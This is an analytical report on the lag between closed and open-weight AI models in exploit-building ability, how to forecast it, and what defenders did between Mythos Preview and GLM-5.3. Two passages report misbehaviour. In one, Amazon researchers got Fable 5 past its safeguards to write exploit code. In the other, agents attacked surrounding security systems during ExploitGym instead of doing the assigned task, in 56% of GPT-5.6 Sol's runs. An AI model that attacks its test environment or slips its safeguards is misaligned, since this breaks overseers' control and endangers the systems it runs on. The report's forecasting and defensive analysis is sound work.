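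Dborin had not taken the prediction seriously. He repeated the calculation on each of 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had barely changed over time, at just under five months. In coding, open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most other benchmarks the lag had grown moderately. A forecast of five months would also have differed from Raschka's figure, but by less than the forecast of zero.

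A straight line misleads partly because the closed frontier rises in steps. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. If it had scored 4% lower, it would have matched the 323 scored by Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. Its lag would then have more than doubled, to 148 days, because the first closed model to reach 323 was Fable 5, in June. Raschka's other figures show no clear trend either: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

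A trend line also tends to look most convincing just before a jump. In the tests by Cloutier and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. OpenAI had spent much of the time before that making GPT-4 cheaper and faster, which gave others time to catch up. But it had released o1-preview three months before V3, and the new reasoning models had reopened the gap.

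The deeper problem with a straight-line forecast is that it ignores how open-weight developers catch up. Copying alone cannot bring the lag to zero, because a developer that copies a method or trains on another model's answers has to wait until there is something to copy. The lag would reach zero only if an open-weight developer made the advances itself or a leading developer published its own best weights. After 3 December, however, the straight line predicts that open-weight models will lead by a growing margin.

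The same mistake is possible with newer data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits growth curves to measurements by METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI models can complete. Closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models do. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. If both rates continued, the two groups would meet after

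$$\frac{\log_2 1.74}{1/3.9 - 1/5.5} \approx 11 \text{ months},$$

or around August 2027. This date deserves no more trust than Dborin's. Mozilla itself describes the gap as one that "resets every release cycle".

### Compute

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, so the lag depends heavily on how much computing power Chinese developers can get. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones during 2025, but they did not. It also argued that America's lasting advantage was its total computing power, and that claim has proved more accurate.

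Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated for Epoch AI that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has roughly the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. They counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. The largest site in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's computing power. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

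*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in total national compute at about nine to one. At the rates of progress that Pilz and colleagues used, that advantage would produce a lag of about 21 months, far longer than the actual one. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, expected the difference in resources to produce a more obviously growing gap, and suggests that it has not because performance rises only with the logarithm of compute. National totals are also a poor guide to training budgets, since much of the American compute probably serves customers. Parrack argues that compute will matter more as AI systems do more of the research, because extra chips will then act as extra researchers. If so, a chip shortage will affect the lag more in the future than it has in the past.

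Chinese developers had partly avoided the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that such chips were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required an export licence for anyone supplying American chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 H100s. That is less than 1% of Horinger's estimated capacity, so the exemption is too small for a major training run.

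The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Kimi K4 would then appear around mid-2027. The sources may want the rule relaxed, but there are signs that it is having an effect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

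Each extra month between open-weight releases adds half a month to the average lag. If each open-weight model is $L$ months behind the closed frontier on release and releases are $I$ months apart, an open-weight model will match a new closed capability after $L$ to $L + I$ months, or $L + I/2$ on average. For Moonshot alone, with $L$ at three months, doubling $I$ from six months to twelve raises the average lag from six months to nine.

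Moonshot and others published the weights of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro within 141 days, or one every 47 days on average, so if only Moonshot slowed down, another developer would probably fill most of the gap. But the rule applies to all Chinese developers, and a shortage could also make each model weaker on release, which would increase $L$ itself.

Huawei is unlikely to replace the lost chips soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

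### Distillation

Distillation shortens the time a follower needs to catch up, because training on a closed model's answers takes fewer resources than working out how to produce good ones from scratch.

American companies and officials say Chinese developers do this on a huge scale. The News International reports that Anthropic disclosed in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts that in July the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a "sophisticated internal platform" to distil American models covertly. The number of exchanges roughly indicates the effort involved, but not how much distillation improved the resulting models.

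Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that he did not think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance. His view carries some weight because OpenAI is one of the companies trying to stop distillation. Lambert also thinks people overstate its effect. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds, so their models depend less on a stronger model's answers. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he predicted that changes in distillation would not decide the balance between open and closed models.

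Some evidence from the Chinese companies suggests that the lag could grow instead. DeepSeek's researchers reportedly estimated in October that losing all access to distillation could lengthen their lag from 3–6 months to nine months. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the release has been delayed. One of The Business Times' sources attributes part of the delay to better safeguards against distillation, and says the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

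These accounts are compatible because distillation can save a developer several months without explaining most of what its model can do. DeepSeek's estimate implies that distillation saves three to six months. Only blocking distillation completely would remove all of that saving, and no developer has shown that it can do this.

Distillation probably shortens the lag less for hacking than for general capability. Only selected defenders could use Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it, and Fable 5 came with classifiers meant to block cyber requests. Unless Z.ai got past these barriers, it could not have copied much exploit-building skill from either model. Z.ai may have distilled general coding skill, but GLM-5.3 more likely learned to build exploits by practicing in Z.ai's own training environments.

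### The spread of methods

Z.ai's retraining of GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 is the clearest example of how quickly a lag can shrink without a new base model. With a two-hour limit, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of the 869 exploitation tasks in ExploitGym, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2, according to Z.ai scores listed by noze. Fable 5 solved 181 of the same tasks, so a substantial gap remained.

Such gains still take compute, since reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt a task many times. But a developer can make them without the cost and delay of training another base model, which limits how much warning time a chip rule can add. On 23 November, four days after the rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, again building on an existing model of about 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large.

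Methods also spread between open-weight developers. For example, DeepSeek designed the attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates words in a text to one another) used in GLM-5.2. Lambert thinks this open borrowing helps Chinese developers settle on good techniques faster than American companies, whose employees exchange secrets informally. So when one Chinese developer finds a better method, a forecaster should expect several others to use it in their next releases.

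Millions of people use closed developers' agents for real work, and the companies can train on what succeeds, which is an advantage that is harder to copy. Interconnects describes this as the first clear technical area where closed developers could dominate. The advantage would lengthen the lag most for office work and least for exploit building, where a program can automatically check whether an attempt worked.

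### Developers' decisions

A capable model does not advance the open-weight frontier unless its developer publishes the weights. Alibaba, long one of the main open-weight developers, launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without publishing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). The lag between American and Chinese models can therefore shrink while the lag between closed and open-weight models grows.

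Other developers may have less reason to publish their weights in future. Z.ai's product director, Zixuan Li, said in late 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now" to persuade people abroad to use the company's models. That reason weakens once a company has customers. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding difficulties, possibly before the end of 2026, and expects these to affect their models three to nine months later. Moonshot shows little sign of such difficulties. *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was considering a $5 billion share sale in September.

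Governments can force developers to stop publishing weights. Uren reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on new open-weight models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the lag would depend on American open-weight models. In Raschka's figures for December, the score of the American model Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier and that of the Chinese model K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, so the lag would have been nearly three months longer without the Chinese models. It would probably not have kept growing indefinitely. Interconnects argues that training a model near the frontier is cheap enough for some other country to do it and publish the result.

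Meta could move the lag in the opposite direction. It has promised open weights for its Muse Spark model, and Lambert's October lecture slides, *Open Language Models* (2026), include the terms of a Muse Spark Open licence. When a developer releases the weights of its own closed model, the lag for that model's capabilities is the time the developer waits before the release. The licence requires some companies to make a separate agreement with Meta, but that requirement will not deter a criminal who has the weights.

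Closed developers also decide when the public lag begins. Raschka notes that they may have reached the scores in his chart with private models earlier. In July, according to Uren, OpenAI was testing a model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, its best public one. Suppose a closed developer finishes a model four months before releasing it, and an open-weight developer releases a model that matches it three months after that release. The public lag is three months, but the lag in ability is seven, minus any time the open-weight developer held its model back. A longer holding period gives defenders more time only if the closed developer tells them what the private model can do.

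### From causes to a range

A forecaster can combine these causes in four steps:

1. Take the recent range of lags for the particular ability, preferably from several testers.
2. Add the likely wait for the next strong open-weight release.
3. Adjust the short and long ends for each cause, without counting the same delay twice.
4. State the range with its start and end points.

Suppose a closed developer announces a model in December 2026 that is much better at building exploits. This forecast estimates how long after that announcement someone will publish the weights of a comparable model. It starts from AISI's range of four to seven months, which also covers most of the other cyber estimates.

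| Consideration | Change in months | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|
| Recent lag in cyber capability | – | 4 to 7 |
| Wait for the next strong open-weight model | 0 to +2 | 4 to 9 |
| Chip rule and blocked distillation | 0 to +3 | 4 to 12 |
| Further training of an existing open-weight model | −1 to 0 | 3 to 12 |

These adjustments are judgment calls. The two months are based on the longest recent gap between strong open-weight releases, 68 days. A single allowance covers both the chip rule and the blocks on distillation because they delay the same models. That allowance is three months, the low end of the delay DeepSeek's researchers expected from a complete loss of distillation, because the present loss is only partial.

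The short end of the forecast was lowered by a month because GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview after only 4.7 months. AISI had put the lag of open-weight models from 2025 at 6 to 10 months, so someone using that range in April would have expected the lag to last at least a month longer than it did.

A twelve-month lag is unlikely because it would require several delays at once. Six or seven months is a reasonable central estimate, partly because developers may have trained many of the models they will publish in early 2027 before the rule took effect. A defender should still plan for three months, because overestimating the lag would leave systems exposed, which is worse than finishing the work early.

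There is no measured range for the lag in models' ability to help with biological weapons. The best substitute is the lag in general capability. Estimates of that lag for 2026 range from about three months (Raschka, in December) and four months (Epoch AI's average) to about eight months (CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro). A forecast for biology needs a much wider range, extending both lower and higher.

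Some events should prompt a new forecast immediately:

- **GLM-5.5 appears.** If it arrives by the end of 2026 and performs close to the closed frontier, the allowance for chips and distillation is too large. A release after March 2027 would suggest that it is too small, unless another developer has filled the gap.
- **Washington changes how it applies the chip rule.** Generous licensing would restore much of the lost compute, and a lower threshold would remove more.
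- **Beijing restricts open weights, or another leading Chinese developer follows Alibaba.** The forecast should then rest on the best developers still publishing.
- **Meta or another closed developer publishes a frontier model, or someone steals and leaks one.** The lag for that model's capabilities ends that day, whatever the range was.
- **Testers find a large gain from retraining an existing open-weight model.** Others can apply the same method to weights they already have, so the short end should come down before the next release.
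- **A closed developer makes another large jump.** The forecaster should start a new count for the new capability and keep the old one running, because open-weight models may match the earlier level on schedule while falling further behind the frontier.

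## Working out how much of the lag is usable warning

Even if open-weight models take six months to match a closed one, defenders have less than six months to prepare. They lose time while someone tests the closed model, publishes the result and gives them access to the tools they need. They gain time if the developer warns them before releasing the model. The usable warning is

$$W = L + N - (T + D + A).$$

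$L$ is the lag from the closed model's first release, including a restricted one, to the publication of comparable open weights. $N$ is how much notice, if any, the developer gives before that release. $T$, $D$ and $A$ are the delays for testing, disclosure and access, counted from the notice or, if there was none, from the release. If $W$ is negative, defenders are ready to start only after attackers can download the model.

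The 143 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 gave different defenders very different amounts of warning.

| Defender | Lag | Wait for news | Wait for access | Usable warning in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing partner from the first day | 143 | 0 | 0 | 143 |
| Hospital that only needs to know | 143 | 0 | – | 143 |
| Outside maintainer who needs a model of that class | 143 | 0 | 129 | 14 |
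| Company that waits for CAISI's test of GLM-5.3 | 143 | 163 | – | −20 |

Access matters only for work that requires the model. A hospital can install overdue updates and disconnect old machines without it, so it can start as soon as it hears about the model. But most outside maintainers who needed a Mythos-class model had to wait for the hosted GLM-5.3, which attackers could use too.

### Notice before a release

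On 7 August 2026 OpenAI warned the public about Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concluded the night before, after a few days of tests, that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for the model. A model gets that rating if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also gets the rating if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets, given only a goal.

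OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, when the model was still unreleased. $N$ was therefore at least 25 days, and $T$ and $D$ were close to zero. If OpenAI had waited until it was certain before saying anything, defenders would have lost those 25 days, which is more than a sixth of the lag if it is as long as the one before GLM-5.3.

The August notice contained no test scores, so readers could use it to justify hiring staff or rehearsing emergency updates, but not to work out which software to worry about. The September post was more specific. Astra had built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. Astra had also turned an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system into one with full control.

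Part of this notice existed only because OpenAI had delayed Astra's release to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI planned to give the advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and to more defenders later, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also expected the safeguards to hinder some legitimate security work at launch. For a defender outside the first group, $A$ had no known end date.

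### Why tests of the open-weight model come too late

| Open-weight model | Tester | Result published | Days after the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 17 July | 31 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 17 July | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | 23 July | −4 (planned date) |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | 17 September | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | 29 September | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | 63 |

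Almost all of these tests confirmed that a capability had already arrived, so they gave no warning of it. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, and CAISI (2026) finished testing the model 22 days later and published its findings nine days after that. Faster work would help only a little, because nobody outside the developer can test a model before the developer provides access to it.

Kimi K3 was an exception because Moonshot offered it as a hosted service 11 days before it planned to release the weights. UK AISI and CAISI published fairly reassuring results within a week. If the results had been worse, the remaining four days would have been enough for emergency updates and little else.

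Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for 14 days, but CAISI's assessment appeared 34 days after the hosted service opened, so the only figures available before the weights were released were Z.ai's own. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and arranged for vetted security partners to evaluate it during the delay. Japan's institute later got almost the same ExploitBench score, so defenders who relied on Z.ai's score in August had a roughly accurate figure.

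A late test can also give false reassurance. The Japanese institute's reassuring report of 2 October relied on results for GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 had been available to download for 35 days. The institute's later results are still useful for deciding what to patch first. 日本時事新聞 describes a proposal to check which flaws a model exploited, then whether an organisation runs the affected software, exposes it to the internet and has installed the fix. The institute has not tested whether these checks help anyone prioritise patches better.

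The warning therefore has to come from tests of the closed model, and one round of tests may not be enough. AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer version. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed both of AISI's simulated networks, including one that no model had solved before. Defenders who relied on the first result would have prepared for a weaker model.

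### The time before attackers adopt the model

Attackers may take weeks or months to start using a new open-weight model. This delay gives defenders extra time, but they should leave it out of $W$ because they can rarely observe when it ends.

The margin is also likely to shrink with each release. A gang that set up GLM-5.2 in June already had the hardware and software to run GLM-5.3, which has the same base. Attackers don't always need to pay for hardware, either. According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese institute cites reports of attackers installing open-weight models on cloud systems they had broken into.

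### Planning on the short cases

An average lag is the wrong figure to plan on, because finishing late is worse than finishing early. The seven lags in general capability calculated from Epoch AI's May table average 4.5 months, but a defender who needed 4.5 months to prepare would have been late for three of them.

It is safer to plan on a low percentile of past lags. If the next lag comes from the same distribution as the last $n$, the chance that it is shorter than the $k$-th shortest of them is

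$$\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

For cyber capability, the low estimates for five open-weight models released in 2026 are:

- GLM-5.1: about 2 months
- Kimi K3: 3.5 months
- GLM-5.2: 4 months
- GLM-5.3: 4.7 months
- DeepSeek V4-Pro: 5 months

The estimate for GLM-5.1 comes from *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, which describes a private test of ten hacking scenarios built from flaws the testers had found themselves, including one that let them take over accounts at a large American bank. GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6, which was about two months older. This is weaker evidence than AISI's 70 tasks, on which GLM did not match Opus 4.6 until the later GLM-5.2. But leaving out the shortest lag because its source is weak would defeat the purpose of planning for short cases.

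With five lags, a two-month plan has a one-in-six chance of finishing late and a 3.5-month plan has a one-in-three chance, so the risk for a three-month plan is between the two. The true risk is probably somewhat lower, because these lags leave out the wait for the next strong open-weight release.

A longer record can make a plan look safer than it is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* lists 23 lags in general capability, the shortest being 2.2 months. The formula gives the next lag a 4% chance of being shorter. But 2.2 months was close to normal by the time the series ended in June 2026. Older, longer lags should count for little when the conditions that produced them have changed.

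Usable warning is the chosen lag minus the delays, which take up a larger share of a short lag. Suppose testing and disclosure take 25 days and access takes another 30. A lag of 143 days then leaves 88 days of usable warning, but a lag of three months (91 days) leaves only 36. Thirty-six days is enough to clear a backlog of updates but not to replace a hospital's old equipment.

### What a fixed lag means when capability grows quickly

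How much weaker open-weight models are depends on both the lag in months and how fast capability grows. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If task length doubles every $d$ months, a lag of $L$ months means that the best closed models can complete tasks $2^{L/d}$ times as long as the best open-weight models can.

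| Estimate | Doubling time | 4-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.4 | 1.8 |

At AISI's February rate, closed models can complete tasks 1.8 times as long as open-weight models that are four months behind, and 2.8 times as long as those seven months behind. According to The Decoder, Lyptus found a much slower rate over the whole period since 2019, with a doubling every 9.8 months, so growth has sped up in its data too.

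If the lag stays at four months, the ratio between the task lengths that closed and open-weight models can handle stays the same, but the difference in hours grows. When closed models could handle 16-minute tasks, as AISI estimated for Sonnet 4.5, open-weight models four months behind could handle tasks of about nine minutes. Once closed models reach eight hours, open-weight models will be at about four and a half, a gap of three and a half hours of expert work instead of seven minutes.

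Defenders also have to prepare for more than the ability testers first found. A defence built for that ability may be adequate on the day the open weights appear, but a year later, if the lag and rate of growth stay the same, it would face open-weight models that can handle tasks nearly six times as long.

AISI warns that its trend is neither a forecast nor a law. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. A more serious limit is that only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of faster growth. The factors also describe task length, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

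### Errors in published claims

Readers can easily start counting from the wrong date. When AISI published its range of four to seven months on 17 July, Mythos Preview had been public knowledge for 101 days. Someone who counted four months from that date would have expected a comparable open-weight model in mid-November, but GLM-5.3's weights appeared 42 days after AISI published the range. Loose wording causes smaller errors. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview "five months ago", when nearly six had passed.

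Another error is to treat notice to a few firms as notice to everyone. Fasano and colleagues write that Project Glasswing gave trusted defenders a head start, which is true of the organisations Anthropic selected. Other organisations benefited only when someone fixed a flaw in software they used and they installed the fix. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai criticised Anthropic for this, arguing that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai has a product to promote, and its solution would also give the tools to attackers, but it is right that these groups were left out. Any claim about a head start should specify who got it and whether they had access to the model or only knew about it.

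Many claims also assume that someone will test for the next dangerous ability. If nobody does, $T$ has no end and even a long lag gives no warning. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking the ExploitGym test. After the break-in, OpenAI designed a check that used the test's hardest tasks to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

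Existing tests can also become too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the benchmark cannot measure further improvement. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. AISI is adding active defences to its cyber tests, which have had none.

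## What was done in the months between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Between the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and the release of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders their strongest models for security work. Most defenders had no access, and those who did found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. In the same period, five governments issued a joint warning, and a US order took two of Anthropic's models offline for almost three weeks.

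### Project Glasswing in April and May

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in Mythos Preview credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, so the longest head start over GLM-5.3 was more than 143 days.

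Partners mostly used the model to search for unknown flaws in their own code and in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had done the same before the launch. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The developers had fixed both flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

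Anthropic reported on 22 May, in an update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. The update covers only the first 45 days, and Fasano and colleagues were still using its figure of 10,000 in late September, so the total by 28 August was probably higher.

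### How many flaws had fixes by 28 August

There appears to be no public count of how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners fixed, but large companies that control their own code seem to have sped up their patching. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

Work on open-source software is better documented, because Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and keeps a running count. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November, and a post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) quotes the numbers of reports and fixes for 22 May. The figures closest to GLM-5.3's release come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written when Glasswing was nearly five months old. Garrity works for the security company VulnCheck.

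| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Around the end of August | 26,153 | About 2,500 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

The best estimate is that maintainers had fixed a little over 400 flaws by 28 August. If they worked at a steady pace between the May and November counts, the total on that date would have been 415, close to the 421 on Anthropic's dashboard when Garrity looked. But Garrity found only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's more detailed ledger and could not reconcile that number with the dashboard's. Even by the dashboard's count, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in five of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

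Garrity also calculates that developers had fixed 0.8% of all findings. That percentage understates their progress, because most of the findings were candidates that no person had checked yet.

As early as May, the security writer Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers customarily get before a flaw becomes public, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded.

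The November count makes the first reason less convincing. The 90 days had run out by 20 August for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes known in November were for those flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known fix. Some of those were false alarms, since Anthropic had sent many reports unchecked, and some projects may have fixed flaws quietly. Overload probably explains much of the rest. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Between May and November, the number of reported flaws without a known fix roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

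Some reports did not deserve urgent attention. Garrity found that, among the findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Of five flaws reported in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, only one was a real vulnerability. Anthropic does not explain who rated the partners' 10,000 flaws, so that number may be inflated too.

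Fixes also protect only the people who install them, and Anthropic does not count installations. Until users update, attackers can use a published fix to find the vulnerability it repairs. Epoch AI demonstrated this by developing exploits from Firefox's fixes.

Firms repairing their own software had staff with the authority to change the code, and they moved much faster than volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, users patched over 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7. That model was on general sale, so they did not need an invitation to use Mythos Preview.

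### Wider access in June

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which brought the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each new member had to meet the company's security requirements to get access. Anthropic chose organisations whose failure would do the most damage, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

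Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 87 days later. Anthropic's forecast was about many companies, but a single open release is enough to end the warning time. A new partner that planned on having six months, the short end of Anthropic's range, would have finished three months late.

OpenAI also reserved its strongest tools for vetted defenders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using the models that are best at building exploits. In late June OpenAI made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that the model outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. On 22 June OpenAI announced Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm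 Trail of Bits to make open-source software more secure.

### The US order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

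Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

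Anthropic wanted to resume sales, so its account is not neutral. A government that learns of a bypass three days after a release also has reason to act before it knows how serious the bypass is. Withdrawing a closed model is one of the few controls that work at that stage. But the order cut off defenders. The effect on Project Glasswing was smaller than the Bloomberg headline suggests, because the order covered only the two new models and partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview.

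The government eased the order in stages. On 26 June it let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Both models returned on 1 July, but when Anthropic announced their return, it was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other domestic and foreign partners.

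By then Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. To avoid a repeat of the dispute, Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others a common scale for the severity of bypasses. Severity in the draft depends on how much ability a bypass unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

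### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline, the heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published a joint appeal to business leaders. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) warned that frontier models would transform attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

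The agencies recommended five measures:

1. Disconnect systems that don't need outside access.
2. Install security updates faster.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer receive support.
4. Limit who can reach critical systems, and require strong authentication.
5. Rehearse the response to a break-in.

The agencies acknowledged that none of this advice was new. A small company can start on most of it without any AI model, so it was more widely useful than membership of Project Glasswing. But the statement came 76 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, offered no money or staff, and did not mention open-weight models. GLM-5.3's weights came out 67 days later, which is rarely enough time for the third measure.

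The agencies also urged organisations to use AI for defence. Fable 5, the strongest model Anthropic had put on general sale, was then unavailable, but anyone could download GLM-5.2.

### The White House framework

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) addresses two of the problems Project Glasswing had run into. It directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate the search for flaws and decide which to fix first. It also directed the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including "covered frontier models" where appropriate.

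The deadlines for that second task were in the wrong sequence. The department had 30 days to issue directives and guidance on access, but other agencies had 60 days to decide which models counted as covered. Those agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it. The order ruled out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

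Officials reviewed a draft of the framework with AI companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the draft covered only closed models and would not restrict open models after their release. The draft did not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk. The White House did not plan to publish the text, and Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune that only companies that might take part would know the details.

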